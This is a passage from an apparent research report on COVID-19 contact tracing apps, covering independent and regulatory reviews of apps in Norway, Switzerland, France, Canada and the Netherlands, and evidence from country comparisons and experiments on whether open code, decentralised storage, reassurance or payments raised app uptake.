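- The institute had been able to compare the app's results with manual tracing for only 28 people, too few to adjust the method for identifying close contacts.
- On 1 June it still had no working system for anonymising or analysing the movement data.
- Official estimates put the number of infected people in Norway at between 50 and 550, and at least 13 EU countries had developed apps that used only Bluetooth.
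- The online service through which users could see their own data had not worked since the launch.

Someone with only the source code could have established almost none of this. The authority also drew on the expert group's report, so the two reviews complemented each other.

The health institute disagreed with the halt. Its director, Camilla Stoltenberg, warned in a statement on the institute's website that it would weaken Norway's preparedness for new outbreaks, according to Science Norway. Few infections meant few chances to test the app, and an app switched on only after an outbreak has begun cannot trace contacts made before then. The institute had just presented its first analysis of the app's data, which showed that people had begun to keep less distance around 10 May. The data therefore had some use by then, but the analysis did not show that contact tracing needed GPS.

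The institute stopped collecting data on 16 June and announced that it would delete what it had. On the same day, parliament voted to separate the two purposes. The authority had said it might reconsider if the institute showed a greater benefit, if the institute changed the app substantially, or if infections changed drastically. The authority imposed the temporary ban in July, and the health authorities abandoned the app in September.

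### How the replacement differed

The second Smittestopp used the Apple-Google framework and code from Denmark's app. It kept contact records on the phone, did not collect location data and was used only to warn contacts. It was also developed far more openly. The health institute (FHI) kept a log, *Oppdateringer om arbeidet med nye Smittestopp*, which records twice-weekly meetings with outside advisers, including programmers, municipal doctors and people who knew the needs of blind or elderly users. The institute published the code on 17 November 2020, before the launch planned for 21 December. But it published the test reports, including a summary of a simulated attack, only in May 2021, after noticing the omission.

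Some parts remained closed, including the national login service and the register of infections that the app used to confirm a positive test. Arvesen (2021), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, notes that the health authorities could in theory compare the logs of different systems to identify people who had reported an infection. Only a reviewer with access to those logs could check whether anyone had done this.

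*COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* calls the new app harmless but probably useless. By autumn 2021, 5,664 people had used it to warn others, equal to 2.7% of the 210,239 infections registered since its launch. Nobody knew how many people had received a warning. The study points out that the law would have allowed an app to pass contacts to human tracers, as Iceland's app did. The health institute chose not to include this feature, and public distrust after the first app might have made it impossible.

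### Switzerland's public test

Switzerland appointed no reviewers for its public test. The National Cyber Security Centre, a federal agency, released the code on 28 May 2020 and let anyone report faults through an online form, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Covid-19 contact tracing app ready for privacy testing*. The centre ranked the reports by severity and published a list with each one's date, impact and status. *SwissCovid* (2020) reports that the test ran alongside a pilot with military personnel and civil servants.

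Two government security teams also spent several weeks testing all the Swiss components and reported the faults they found to the developers (NCSC's *Current reports*). The teams probably had better access than the public, but they worked for the same government that ran the app, so their review was not independent.

The centre's final report appeared on 24 June, the day before the national launch. Based on the percentages it gives, people submitted about 80 reports. Of these, 16 suggested changes to wording, translations or design, and six were general questions about using the app. The NCSC (2020) wrote that the federal experts concluded the system adequately protected users' privacy and security.

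The test's confidentiality rules also limited public debate. Vaudenay and Vuagnoux submitted their critical report on 5 June but could not publish it until 16 June. Parliament was debating the law on the app during those 11 days. *The Dark Side of SwissCovid* complains that others were already criticising the report while Vaudenay and Vuagnoux could not release it. Confidentiality gives developers time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it, but there is less reason for it when the criticism concerns the basic design, such as the app's dependence on Apple and Google, which could not be changed quickly.

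Before launch, the test missed a fault in how the server checked the signatures on digital passes that authorise requests. The developers updated the live server on 27 July and published the correction three days later, according to BACS's *Current reports* (2026), a log maintained by the centre's successor. Updating the server first was safer than the order Germany's developers chose that October. The centre opened another public test for version 2.0 on 9 June 2021 and reported the results on 1 July (NCSC's *Abschlussbericht Public Security Test des SwissCovid Proximity Tracing Systems 2.0* (2021)).

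### France and Canada

France's data protection authority, CNIL, examined the StopCovid app before and after its launch on 2 June 2020. The government had to consult CNIL, which published opinions on the plan in April and on the draft decree in late May. CNIL accepted the app in principle but asked for better information for users, a right to have data erased and public access to the whole source code.

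CNIL then used its power to inspect the system in operation. In July it gave the health ministry formal notice to correct several breaches of data protection law. One was the upload of unfiltered contacts, which Leurent had already found from outside and which still affected users of the first version. Others were harder to find in code, such as gaps in the ministry's assessment of privacy risks and in its contract with Inria, the institute that ran the project. The app stayed in operation, and CNIL closed the case in early September after the ministry made the corrections.

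Canada's privacy commissioner reviewed COVID Alert at the health department's request and published the results on 31 July 2020, the day the app launched. The commissioner supported the app on condition that the government monitored its effectiveness and shut it down if it did not work. Under the federal Privacy Act, the commissioner could only make recommendations. The government maintained that the app collected no personal information and that the act therefore did not apply.

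The later federal evaluation could cover whether COVID Alert had been useful, which nobody could know at launch. However, the government that had run the app also produced the evaluation, and the app's design had left little data to evaluate. Canada closed the app in June 2022.

### Reviews by hired companies

New America does not name the company that reviewed India's Aarogya Setu or say what the company examined, so the reviewers may have missed the app's faults or may never have looked at the parts that contained them. Experts had also reviewed Australia's COVIDSafe before outsiders found serious faults in it.

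The Dutch health ministry also hired companies, but their findings are public. In *Source Code Review*, Brücker, Moonen and colleagues examined the CoronaMelder app for the security firm Secura. Their report is marked confidential, yet it appears among the government's official publications. A second firm, Radically Open Security, reviewed the server code and the cryptography within a fixed amount of time. Among other faults, it found that the server did not delete old keys and that outsiders could largely distinguish infected users' keys from the decoy keys meant to hide them.

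### Reviewers' powers compared

| Review | Who chose the reviewers | Access | Reported | Power over the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, expert group | Health ministry | App code, finished server code and staff, but not the live system | 7 days before launch and 32 days after | None |
| Norway, data protection authority | Permanent regulator | Internal documents and written answers | 57 days after launch | Could ban data processing |
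| Switzerland, public test | Nobody, as anyone could take part | Published code and the Swiss part of the system | 1 day before launch | None |
| France, CNIL | Permanent regulator | Plans and draft decree, then inspections | Before launch and in the second month after | Could order corrections |
| Canada, privacy commissioner | Permanent regulator | Information from the health department | On launch day | Could only recommend |

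The Norwegian experts had the most direct access to the code, but the government ignored their advice, which it was free to do. The regulator had more effect, although it saw less of the software.

### Did review slow the response?

These cases show little sign that reviews delayed launch, which matters because delaying a useful app in an emergency could lead to deaths. Norway's experts took five days to produce their preliminary report. The Swiss test took four weeks, but it overlapped with the pilot and with parliament's work on the law, which the app needed anyway. France and Canada launched their apps within days of the published reviews.

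The Norwegian halt is the only clear interruption, and it left the country without an app for about six months. Much of that time passed before development of the replacement began, because the ministry did not commission it until early October. That left 11 weeks until the planned launch, including the time needed to choose a contractor. By late October the health institute was working towards a launch on 21 December, and it met that date despite the advisers' meetings and a series of public workshops on risks.

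The halt probably prevented few warnings in the short term. According to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem*, the first app had notified nobody beyond those human tracers had already found. It is unknown whether the app would have become useful by the autumn, as the health institute expected.

An earlier review might have avoided the halt. The health institute completed its privacy assessment on 13 April, three days before the launch, too late to change the design. *Contact tracing applications* (Baker, 2022), a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, recommends involving data protection authorities from the development stage. The institute did so the second time, meeting the regulator in early October, before choosing a company to build the app.

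## Whether open and decentralised apps were used more

Supporters of open code and decentralised storage hoped these features would attract users as well as prevent abuse. Liberties, the campaign group that surveyed European apps, wrote that Germany had relied on transparency and public debate and was "rewarded with one of the highest download rates in Europe". *Analyzing the Essential Attributes of Nationally Issued COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* similarly says that transparency "likely facilitates trust". Neither source tested its claim. A fair test would need countries whose apps differed in openness or storage but in little else, and such countries are hard to find.

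### The comparison of 105 apps

*Making Tracks* is the broadest comparison of the two designs. It was published by Dataswyft, a company that provides accounts in which people store their personal data. Dataswyft identified more than 130 apps and collected detailed information on 105. On average, decentralised apps gained 0.40% of a country's internet users a day and centralised ones 0.20%. Apps on the Apple-Google framework gained 0.42% a day and all others 0.21%. Most decentralised apps ran on the framework, so the two pairs of figures are close, and it is hard to separate the effect of decentralised storage from that of Apple and Google's software.

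Dataswyft was developing its own app, ShareTrace, with a team led by Case Western Reserve University and money from the British funding body Innovate UK. ShareTrace was meant to combine features of both designs, so the company would not obviously have gained from a finding in favour of decentralised storage, but it had an interest in finding that people prefer apps that give them control over their data.

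### What else differed between the countries

At least six other things could have produced the gap or hidden a larger one:

- Country size. Dataswyft found that apps in countries with fewer than half a million inhabitants had reached 53% of internet users on average, compared with 22% for all national apps. In countries of five to six million people the average was 42%, and no app in that group had reached less than 25%.
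- Launch date. If most people who want an app install it in the first weeks, its average daily gain falls as it ages. An app that 20% of internet users install within 50 days, and nobody afterwards, has gained 0.40% a day by day 50 but only 0.20% a day by day 100. Singapore and Australia launched centralised apps before the Apple-Google framework was available, so their apps had more time for the average to fall.
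- The Apple-Google framework. Centralised apps detected contacts poorly on iPhones, which gave people a reason to delete them wherever the data went. In June 2020 France's digital minister said that several tens of thousands of people a day were uninstalling StopCovid, and the Ada Lovelace Institute reports that he blamed the app's poor performance.
- Mandates. Qatar's closed, centralised and compulsory app reached 91% of the population, the highest share among the 50 apps in *Improvement of Contact Tracing with Citizen’s Distributed Risk Maps*. The median was 12%.
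- Publicity. Denmark, Estonia and Croatia set aside money to advertise their apps, according to European Data Journalism Network's *EU Track and Trace*. The Dutch health ministry stopped actively promoting its app soon after the launch.
- Wealth. People in richer countries are more likely to own a phone recent enough to run the app. Dataswyft's use of internet users as the base removes only part of this difference. Even in Britain, 49% of eligible people with compatible phones had downloaded the NHS app, but this was only a little over 30% of the whole population, as *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App* notes.

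Country size alone could create the whole gap. In a hypothetical example, people in small countries install apps five times as fast as people in large ones, whatever the design, and small countries mostly choose decentralised apps.

| | Daily downloads, either design | Number of decentralised apps | Number of centralised apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small countries | 0.50% | 30 | 10 |
| Large countries | 0.10% | 10 | 30 |
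| Average daily downloads | | 0.40% | 0.20% |

The decentralised average is (30 × 0.50% + 10 × 0.10%) ÷ 40, or 0.40%. The centralised average is (10 × 0.50% + 30 × 0.10%) ÷ 40, or 0.20%. These match Dataswyft's figures, even though storage affects no one in the example. The real apps were probably spread more evenly, since Qatar and Singapore are small countries that chose centralised designs.

Mandates probably had the opposite effect. Qatar, India and Singapore all required people to use a centralised app at some point, which raised average uptake for centralised apps. The gap might have been wider among voluntary apps alone.

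The result also depends on when someone counts and how they classify the apps. Quartz's *Global contact tracing app downloads lag behind effective levels* used Sensor Tower's analytics data on 22 countries and found that downloads had reached 15% of the population in only five: Qatar, Israel, Australia, Switzerland and Turkey. Qatar, Australia and Turkey had centralised apps, so this list would have suggested that centralised storage attracted more users. The Ada Lovelace Institute classes Israel's app as centralised too, but *Towards Mass Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps* (2020) calls it decentralised. Singapore's TraceTogether is also hard to classify, because records stayed on the phone until an infected user agreed to upload them. The institute calls it a hybrid. With so few heavily used apps, reclassifying one or two could change the averages noticeably.

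### Downloads and active use

Comparing European countries is fairer because their apps were voluntary and their data protection laws were similar. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development* (Kahnbach, Lehr and colleagues, 2021) gives download figures for 21 national apps from around the end of 2020. Downloads averaged 23% of the population but ranged from 2% in Croatia to 51% in Finland. Ireland reached 45%, Iceland 40%, England and Wales 36%, Germany 29% and France 17%.

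Nearly all of these apps were decentralised, so where the apps stored data cannot explain most of the 26-fold range in uptake. Open code cannot explain most of it either. Ireland and Poland had both published their apps' code by launch, and both used the Apple-Google framework, yet downloads reached 45% of the population in Ireland and 4% in Poland. Germany, which Liberties praised, ranked seventh of the 21. Openness was not enough to make an app popular, though it may have helped a little in Poland, where the ministry's earlier controversies and its compulsory quarantine app could have put people off.

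Download figures are unreliable. For Ireland in 2020, Euronews (2021) quotes a study that put uptake at 26%, while Cullen International gave 40% in November. Growth between the dates probably explains some of the difference. Download totals also include people who later deleted the app, and may count someone twice if they change phones.

Active use is a better measure than downloads, but few countries published it. Representatives of 14 European countries answered a survey for *Innovative Methods Used in Monitoring COVID-19 in Europe*, and only three gave numbers of active users. The table shows download figures from Kahnbach and colleagues alongside estimates of use from Masel and colleagues. Finland's figure for active use comes from the country's own evaluation instead.

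| Country | Downloads, about the end of 2020 | Active use |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 51% | 45% at its peak in spring 2021 |
| England and Wales | 36% | 17–25% in 2020 and 2021 |
| Switzerland | 33% | 19% |
| Germany | 29% | About 34% |
| Netherlands | 25% | 10–16% |

The German figure for use is higher than the figure for downloads, so it must come from a later date or a different kind of count. In England and Wales, active users were between half and about 70% of downloads.

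Use also varied widely among countries with the same framework. Masel and colleagues report use of 8% in Canada and 13% in New Zealand. Canada's privacy commissioner had reviewed and supported the country's app by launch day, so a favourable independent review did not guarantee many users either.

In India and Singapore, mandates make the effect of design even harder to judge. India's Aarogya Setu had 163 million users, more than any of the other 49 apps in *Improvement of Contact Tracing with Citizen’s Distributed Risk Maps*. But Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*, put its uptake in April 2021 at 13% of the population, compared with 82% for TraceTogether in Singapore. Defense One's *The US Pioneered Digital Contact Tracing* (2020) argues that India's central storage increased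 fears of surveillance and made voluntary adoption difficult. According to Masel and colleagues, one of whom worked on Aarogya Setu, uptake rose steeply after the government required smartphone owners to have the app to move freely in public. The share of the population using it still stayed low, probably because many Indians did not own a smartphone.

### Countries that changed their apps

Following one country over time removes differences such as size and wealth, which change little in a year.

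France replaced StopCovid with TousAntiCovid on 22 October 2020 and kept its centralised storage. StopCovid had only run in the background to detect contacts, whereas the new app also displayed infection figures, current restrictions and the pressure on hospitals. According to *Positioning Digital Tracing Applications in the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 1.5 million people (2.3% of the population) had downloaded StopCovid, and TousAntiCovid had reached 13.6 million (20%) by March 2021. *Towards Mass Adoption of Contact Tracing Apps* gives a higher figure for StopCovid, 2.3 million. Uptake therefore grew six- to ninefold even though storage remained centralised.

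The app was also renamed at the relaunch, which coincided with a severe second wave of infections. Fear of infection cannot easily explain the whole rise in downloads, because the number of StopCovid users had hardly changed when the epidemic returned that autumn. Despite the extra downloads, the app was still not effective at warning people. By March 2021 its users had reported 183,377 positive tests and received 107,465 warnings, or about 0.6 warnings per test, compared with about 3.2 for the NHS COVID-19 app.

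Singapore is the clearest case of uptake rising after a government made an app necessary for daily life. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* reports that TraceTogether had about 2 million users (42% of the population) in September 2020 and 4.8 million (90%) a year later. In between, the government linked the app to SafeEntry, the compulsory venue check-in system, and introduced physical tokens for people without a suitable phone.

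It is uncertain how much of the increase came before use became compulsory. Masel and colleagues, who include a member of the TraceTogether team, write in one place that voluntary adoption passed 90% before the app was required for entry to public spaces, but in another that near-universal adoption came only after the app was the sole means of compulsory check-in. Even the earlier users had an incentive, because the government had promised to relax some restrictions once adoption rose from 50% to 70%. The figures may also include token holders. Masel and colleagues estimate that 20% of the population took part using tokens and could not have done so otherwise.

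Australia's COVIDSafe, another centralised app, had about 7 million users (28% of the population) in both September 2020 and September 2021. Australians did not avoid digital tracing in general. In a survey that Masel and colleagues cite, 62% said they always checked in at venues, digitally or on paper, and another 26% said they mostly did. These check-ins gave the authorities more personal information than a decentralised app would have. People may have accepted this simply because venues expected it.

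Norway replaced the first Smittestopp with an open, decentralised app, but Norwegians made only limited use of the second app too. The first app's poor reputation was an obstacle for the second, which came out six months after Germany's. The new design may have had some effect on use, but it did not lead to heavy use in those conditions.

Extra functions may have increased uptake elsewhere. The NHS COVID-19 app let users check in at venues and order tests, and both it and Germany's Corona-Warn-App delivered test results. Masel and colleagues say that adding the EU's certificates of vaccination, testing and recovery prompted another wave of installations. The Dutch health ministry left such functions out of its contact tracing app and put certificates in a separate app. *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App* suggests that extra functions or stronger promotion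 may explain why uptake was higher in some other countries.

An app's functions cannot fully explain how much it was used either. Finland's app had the most downloads per head in Kahnbach and colleagues' comparison, although it mostly linked to outside websites for such information. Some US states offered residents Exposure Notification Express, a simplified version of the Apple-Google system, which Apple and Google promoted by sending prompts to phones. According to Masel and colleagues, it was never used nearly as much as the more successful European apps.

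### What the regressions and multi-country studies found

The available regressions cannot separate the effect of open code on app use from the effects of other features, because their data did not include whether each app's code was open.

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Country- and app-level factors*, analysed 267 COVID-19 apps of various kinds, using data from early 2021. After adjusting for release date, population, national income and internet access, they found that government apps had about eight times as many installations as others, and apps with contact tracing had about 4.5 times as many as apps without it. They found no clear difference between democracies and other countries. The analysis included each app's developer and functions, but not how it stored data or whether its code was open. It also could not distinguish voluntary from compulsory use, which is a serious problem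 because governments could make their own apps compulsory.

Kahnbach and colleagues tested whether better apps had more downloads. Four reviewers rated each of the 21 apps from 1 to 5 for qualities such as appearance and how well it engaged users, but not for storage or open code. Overall quality correlated moderately with uptake (0.35), though the estimate is imprecise with so few apps. Their model predicted downloads of 44% for an app with top marks (range 25% to 61%). It included only one quality measure at a time and did not adjust for publicity or trust in government.

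Political scientist Luciana Cingolani studied 150 countries and found that trust in government mattered more for high uptake than financial, institutional or technological factors, including privacy standards, according to *Trust in government is key for digital infrastructure adoption*, a summary from her university, the Hertie School. Of the three studies, this comes closest to testing design. But the summary does not list open code among the factors, and privacy standards are a poor substitute for it because an app can have open code and still collect a great deal of data.

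No known regression isolates the effect of open code on uptake, and one would be difficult to carry out. *Mining user reviews of COVID contact-tracing apps* (2020) counted 19 open-source apps in December 2020, and Levy and Stewart's figures imply about 31 among those that governments had developed or backed. Either is a small sample for separating the effects of openness, storage, size, wealth, publicity and trust. Open code and decentralised storage also tended to occur together in Europe, so their effects would be hard to distinguish even if someone recorded both. France's app, which was open and centralised, is one of the few exceptions.

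Two large reviews did not settle whether open and decentralised apps were used more. *Digital contact tracing study* (Prodan, Birov and colleagues, 2022), produced for the European Commission, examined apps from 27 countries between January and September 2022. It compared uptake, the speed of warnings, and what had helped or hindered the apps, according to a University of Zurich summary by Tjon-A-Meeuw. The main result in that summary is that warnings could increase testing and shorten the time to a test in some countries. This result is not evidence of why people installed the apps.

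The Ada Lovelace Institute's review of 34 countries found the effect of technical properties on uptake unclear. It had design information for 25 of the countries, 15 of which had chosen decentralised storage. Governments had released the apps without deciding what evidence they would need to judge them, so researchers later had little to compare. The institute also found that poor public communication had left many people with little understanding of what the apps were for and how they worked. Open code or local storage is unlikely to have persuaded people who did not know their app had it.

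## What experiments show about persuading people to install

Experiments can test the appeal of an app's features more directly than comparisons between countries can. Researchers randomly assign each participant a description of an app, so the groups should be alike in other respects. However, most of these experiments recorded only what people said they would do, not whether they installed an app.

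### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people judge invented products whose features vary at random. One participant might read about a health agency's app that stores contact records on the phone and expires when the pandemic ends. Another might read about an Apple and Google app with central storage and no expiry date. Because chance sets each feature separately, decentralised and centralised apps have roughly the same mix of developers and expiry dates. The effect of storage is then a simple difference:

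- effect of decentralised storage = average rating of decentralised apps − average rating of centralised apps

Some researchers show participants two apps and ask which one they would install. This reveals which features people prefer, but not whether they would install either app. Others show each participant a single app and ask how likely they would be to install it. *What Makes People Install a COVID-19 Contact-Tracing App?* (Li, Cobb and colleagues, 2020) argued for showing a single app because this is closer to the real decision, which was whether to install the one app available where people lived.

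Participants in these experiments only say whether they would install an app. They do not have to find it, give up battery life or keep Bluetooth on, and they may want to appear public-spirited. If they exaggerate equally about every version, the experiment still ranks the features correctly but overstates how many installations each would bring.

### Three experiments on storage

Zhang, Kreps and colleagues (2020), in *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*, found a preference for decentralised storage. In June 2020, each participant read a short news article about one invented app. The researchers varied the app's developer, name, data storage, expiry date and technology, and the share of smartphone users it needed to work. Participants rated their likelihood of installing the app an average of 5.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when its storage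 was decentralised rather than centralised. None of the other five features had a statistically significant effect.

British participants preferred a central system if the National Health Service ran it. Horvath, Banducci and James (2020), in *Citizens’ Attitudes to Contact Tracing Apps*, showed each person five pairs of apps in May 2020, while the NHS was testing its centralised app on the Isle of Wight. The options for data storage included a central system run by the NHS, one run by the UK government, and a decentralised system. Some randomly chosen participants first read that data breaches were becoming more common, but this did not change which storage option they preferred.

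In the United States in November 2020, Li and colleagues found that where an app stored its data had almost no effect on people's willingness to install it. Each participant read about one of 144 versions of an app and had to answer quiz questions about it correctly before continuing. The versions included two centralised designs, one using anonymous identifiers and one using people's real identities.

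| | US, June 2020 | UK, May 2020 | US, November 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,883 smartphone owners | 1,504 | 1,963 smartphone users |
| Task | Rate one app from 0 to 100 | Choose between two apps, five times | Rate one app from 1 to 7 |
| Decentralised app | 44% likely to install | Chosen 47.6% of the time | 58.4% would install |
| Centralised app | 39% likely to install | Chosen 55.9% of the time if run by the NHS, 45.9% if run by the government | 60.1% would install with anonymous identifiers, 58.4% with real identities |

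### Why the results differ

In the British experiment, who ran the app mattered more than how it stored data. The NHS and government systems both stored data centrally, yet their scores differed by ten percentage points. The government's central system and the decentralised one differed by less than two. People who trusted the NHS more preferred its system more strongly, but those who trusted it little did not clearly prefer decentralised storage. Horvath and colleagues warned that the result might be hard to apply to other countries because of the NHS's unusual standing with the British public. Neither American experiment found that the provider significantly affected willingness to install.

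Chance does not easily explain the difference between the two American results. Zhang and colleagues found an effect of 5.4% of the length of their scale, which would be about 0.32 points on Li and colleagues' seven-point scale. After adjusting for differences between participants, Li and colleagues estimated that the two centralised designs scored only 0.07 and 0.04 points lower than the decentralised one, with a margin of error of about 0.18. The scales are not strictly equivalent, but Li and colleagues should probably have detected an effect as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found in June.

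The most likely explanation for the different results is the wording. Zhang and colleagues told participants that decentralised storage left data "better protected" and gave health authorities less ability to manage and analyse them. The 5.4-point difference they found therefore reflects responses to that evaluation as well as to the storage design. Li and colleagues described what each design did. For example, the decentralised app matched contacts on the phone using anonymous identifiers, while the centralised ones also gave health authorities statistics on exposures. Participants noticed the difference between the designs. In the group whose app used real identities on a server, 59.1% thought that installing it would put their security and privacy at risk, compared with 52.7% for the decentralised app, but the two groups were equally willing to install.

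An earlier American conjoint study, which Li and colleagues discuss, even found a preference for centralised storage. Its description highlighted the risk that other users of a decentralised app could identify infected people, but not the risk that hackers might break into a central server. Many people probably had no firm view on storage and reacted to whichever risk the description mentioned. The epidemic and public debate had also changed between June and November, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

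Li and colleagues also compared the influence of app design with that of personal characteristics, using *f*², which is the variation a set of factors explains divided by the variation left unexplained. By convention, an *f*² of 0.02 is a small effect and 0.35 a large one. The design features together had an *f*² of 0.006, while personal characteristics, such as worry about COVID-19, attitude to technology and concern for others, had an *f*² of 0.475.

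People would accept more data collection in return for a useful function. If the app uploaded infected users' location histories to help health workers find hotspots, 61.1% would install it, compared with 57.1% if it collected no location data. More people saw a privacy risk in the version with uploads, but they also expected more benefit from it. But a warning that the data might be used for other purposes lowered the share willing to install from 60.1% to 55.3%. Warnings about data breaches and about infected people being identified had no clear effect.

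### Reassurance and explanation

Governments often promoted their apps by promising to protect people's data. *Do you have COVID-19?* (Martínez, Parilli and colleagues, 2021) tested such a promise on 23,184 Mexican adults recruited through Facebook advertisements and state government emails in July 2020. Participants said whether they would install a federal government app for checking symptoms, and whether they would install it if it also traced contacts. Three groups read a short text before answering, and a control group answered without reading one.

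The privacy text opened with a statement that online platforms and apps "can have security issues", followed by a promise that the government was working very hard to protect data privacy, and ended with a question about whether data protection mattered to the reader. In the control group, 93% said they would install the contact tracing app. The privacy text lowered this by 2.9 percentage points and lowered willingness to install the symptom checker by 4.2 points. Much of the change was a shift from "definitely yes" to "I think so". A text about the convenience of online government services, which did not mention privacy, raised willingness to install the symptom checker by 2.4 points but had no clear effect on the contact tracing app.

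The privacy text combined a warning with a reassurance, so the warning alone might have put people off. Martínez and colleagues therefore used a separate sample of about 1,000 people to test a text that left out the warning and called data privacy a government priority. Willingness fell by 4 to 6 points with either privacy text. This evidence is weaker than the main result because, if the five groups were equal in size, each had about 200 people and the standard error of a difference between two groups is about three points. The main sample was also unusual, because no government with a voluntary app came close to 93% uptake.

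Reassurance worked better in Ireland. Before the national launch, Julienne, Lavin and colleagues (2021) had people download different versions of a trial app to their own phones and answer questions while using it (*Behavioral pre-testing of COVID Tracker, Ireland’s contact-tracing app*). Extra assurances about privacy inside the app made participants less concerned and more engaged with it, and the developers used this finding in the final version. Changing how the app presented its purpose made little difference.

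The Irish and Mexican results can both be right. The Irish assurances were about a particular app that people already had in front of them, and an app that records contacts raises the question of privacy anyway. The Mexican text made a general promise about the government and may have introduced a worry people did not have before. Martínez and colleagues suggested that explaining how a particular app protects privacy might persuade people even if general statements do not. But the Irish participants had already agreed to try an app, so they probably did not include the most reluctant people. Ireland's health department funded the test, and the researchers ran it with the app's developer.

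There is less evidence that people trust an app more once they understand how it protects their privacy. *Digital Contact Tracing* (Draper, 2025), an undergraduate research paper, reports a survey of 101 American adults in June 2022. Participants read a description of an app that named either Apple and Google or the US government as its provider. Of the 46 people whose description explained the Apple-Google framework's privacy protections, 16 (35%) said they would trust the app, compared with 18 of the 55 whose description was vague (33%). Those who answered more comprehension questions correctly were not clearly more trusting either.

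Draper thought a larger sample was unlikely to change this result, but the survey was too small to support that. The margin of error on the two-point difference is about 19 points, so the explanation could have had a considerable effect in either direction. Many participants also did not understand the explanation well. Only 10 of the 46 scored above 80% on the comprehension questions.

Zhang and colleagues' larger experiment had a similar result. A third of their participants saw a BBC illustration of how decentralised tracing works, but it improved neither their understanding nor their willingness to install the app. Although every article said the app would not identify anyone by name, 31% of participants believed it would send them the names of infected contacts. Those who misunderstood more were no less willing to install it.

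### From intention to installation

In *Field Evidence of the Effects of Pro-sociality and Transparency*, Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues (2021) helped Louisiana's health department advertise its app through Google and randomly varied the advertisements. The people who saw them did not know they were in an experiment. According to Linux Foundation Public Health (2021), some advertisements appealed to the common good and others to personal benefit, and some included statements about privacy or data collection. The appeal to the common good attracted more clicks. Dooley and colleagues describe their findings on the privacy and data statements as "nuanced", so these had no simple effect. Clicks are better evidence than stated intentions, but many people who click never install the app.

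*Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app* (Munzert, Selb and colleagues, 2021) measured use of Germany's Corona-Warn-App by combining an online survey with tracking data from participants' phones, rather than relying on self-reports. Videos that informed people about the app or encouraged them to use it had very little effect on uptake. In a second experiment, even small payments increased uptake strongly.

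*Data Donations for Digital Contact Tracing* reports a German experiment that followed people for longer. It began in July 2020, about a month after the Corona-Warn-App's launch, with students at the University of Passau. The main analysis covered 173 students who had a suitable phone but had not installed the app. They were randomly assigned to receive nothing, €10 immediately for installing it, or €10 after two weeks if they had kept contact logging on for at least 12 of the 14 days. A fourth group could choose between €10 for themselves and a donation to charity. The experimenters checked each installation by webcam or an authenticated screenshot.

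The table shows the share of each group, including those who never installed the app, who were still using its contact logging.

| Payment | After 14 days | After eight months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 17% |
| €10 immediately | About 40% | 20% |
| €10 after two weeks | 58% | 29% |

Immediate payment was best at getting students to install the app, raising the installation rate by 66 percentage points compared with no payment. But more than half of the students in that group had stopped using it within two weeks. The option of giving the money to charity did not raise installations further.

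After eight months, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. Almost four in five students who had installed the app for an immediate payment had stopped using it, compared with two in five who had installed it without payment. Students most often complained about having to keep Bluetooth on and seeing little or no benefit. The 29% comes from a group of 38 students and the 17% from a group of 52, too few to rule out a useful lasting effect of payments. The students were also younger than most Germans and may have found €10 more attractive.

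The same project compared what students said they would do with what they did. Another 94 students went through the same procedure without payment, but only said whether they would install the app. Among those who did not already have it, the share who said yes was 2.3 times the share who installed it in the unpaid group. When students who already had the app were included, the ratio was 1.5. If Zhang and colleagues' participants exaggerated to the same degree, and equally for both kinds of storage, the 5.4-point advantage of decentralised storage would shrink to between 2.3 and 3.6 points. This estimate is rough because American adults may have exaggerated more or less than German students.

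How much privacy matters may also depend on whether researchers ask for opinions or observe behaviour. *App-cepted?* (2023), Ruhr University Bochum's summary of surveys during the pandemic, reports that willingness to use COVID-19 apps depended heavily on how well the apps protected private data. Among the Passau students, general concern about online privacy did not predict who installed the app, but those who considered the app's data more sensitive were less likely to install it, even though the German app stored contact records on the phone.

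### The missing experiment on open code

Researchers often assumed that open code would attract users. *A Survey on Contact Tracing (2020)* calls publishing the code "an effective way to achieve transparency and trust", and says both matter greatly for wider adoption. *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps (2020)* also calls transparency a key to adoption, but adds that people still have to trust the operators and the makers of their phones. Neither cites an experiment to support the claim about open code.

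No published experiment appears to have varied open code or an independent audit by itself. *Strategies to increase downloads of COVID–19 exposure notification apps* describes an American experiment that tested six features, including accuracy, data sharing and payment, but not open code or an audit. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future* reviewed several conjoint studies and criticised them for concentrating on privacy features. *The Role of Transparency, Trust, and Social Influence on Uncertainty Reduction* is more relevant because it surveyed Germans about transparency and adoption of the Corona-Warn-App, but it did not assign them different levels of openness. People who already trusted the government may have been more inclined both to call the app transparent and to install it.

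A suitable experiment would need a real app with open code and a completed independent review. The health authority would send invitations to install it, randomly varying whether each one mentioned the open code, the review, both or neither. The data storage, the operator and the rest of the text would stay the same. With participants' consent, researchers would verify installations and check several months later whether the app was still active.

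Such an experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people on each side of a comparison is approximately:

- 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of people who install the app with and without the mention. If these are 33% and 30%, each group needs about 3,750 people, or 7,500 in total. Both comparisons could use the same 7,500 people, because half would read about the code and, independently, half would read about the review.

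The invitations could also test whether people respond to what reviewers found or only to the fact that a review took place. Some people told about the review would receive a short summary of its findings, including any remaining faults. If the announcement alone persuaded more people than an unfavourable summary did, a government could gain users by advertising a review without disclosing its results.

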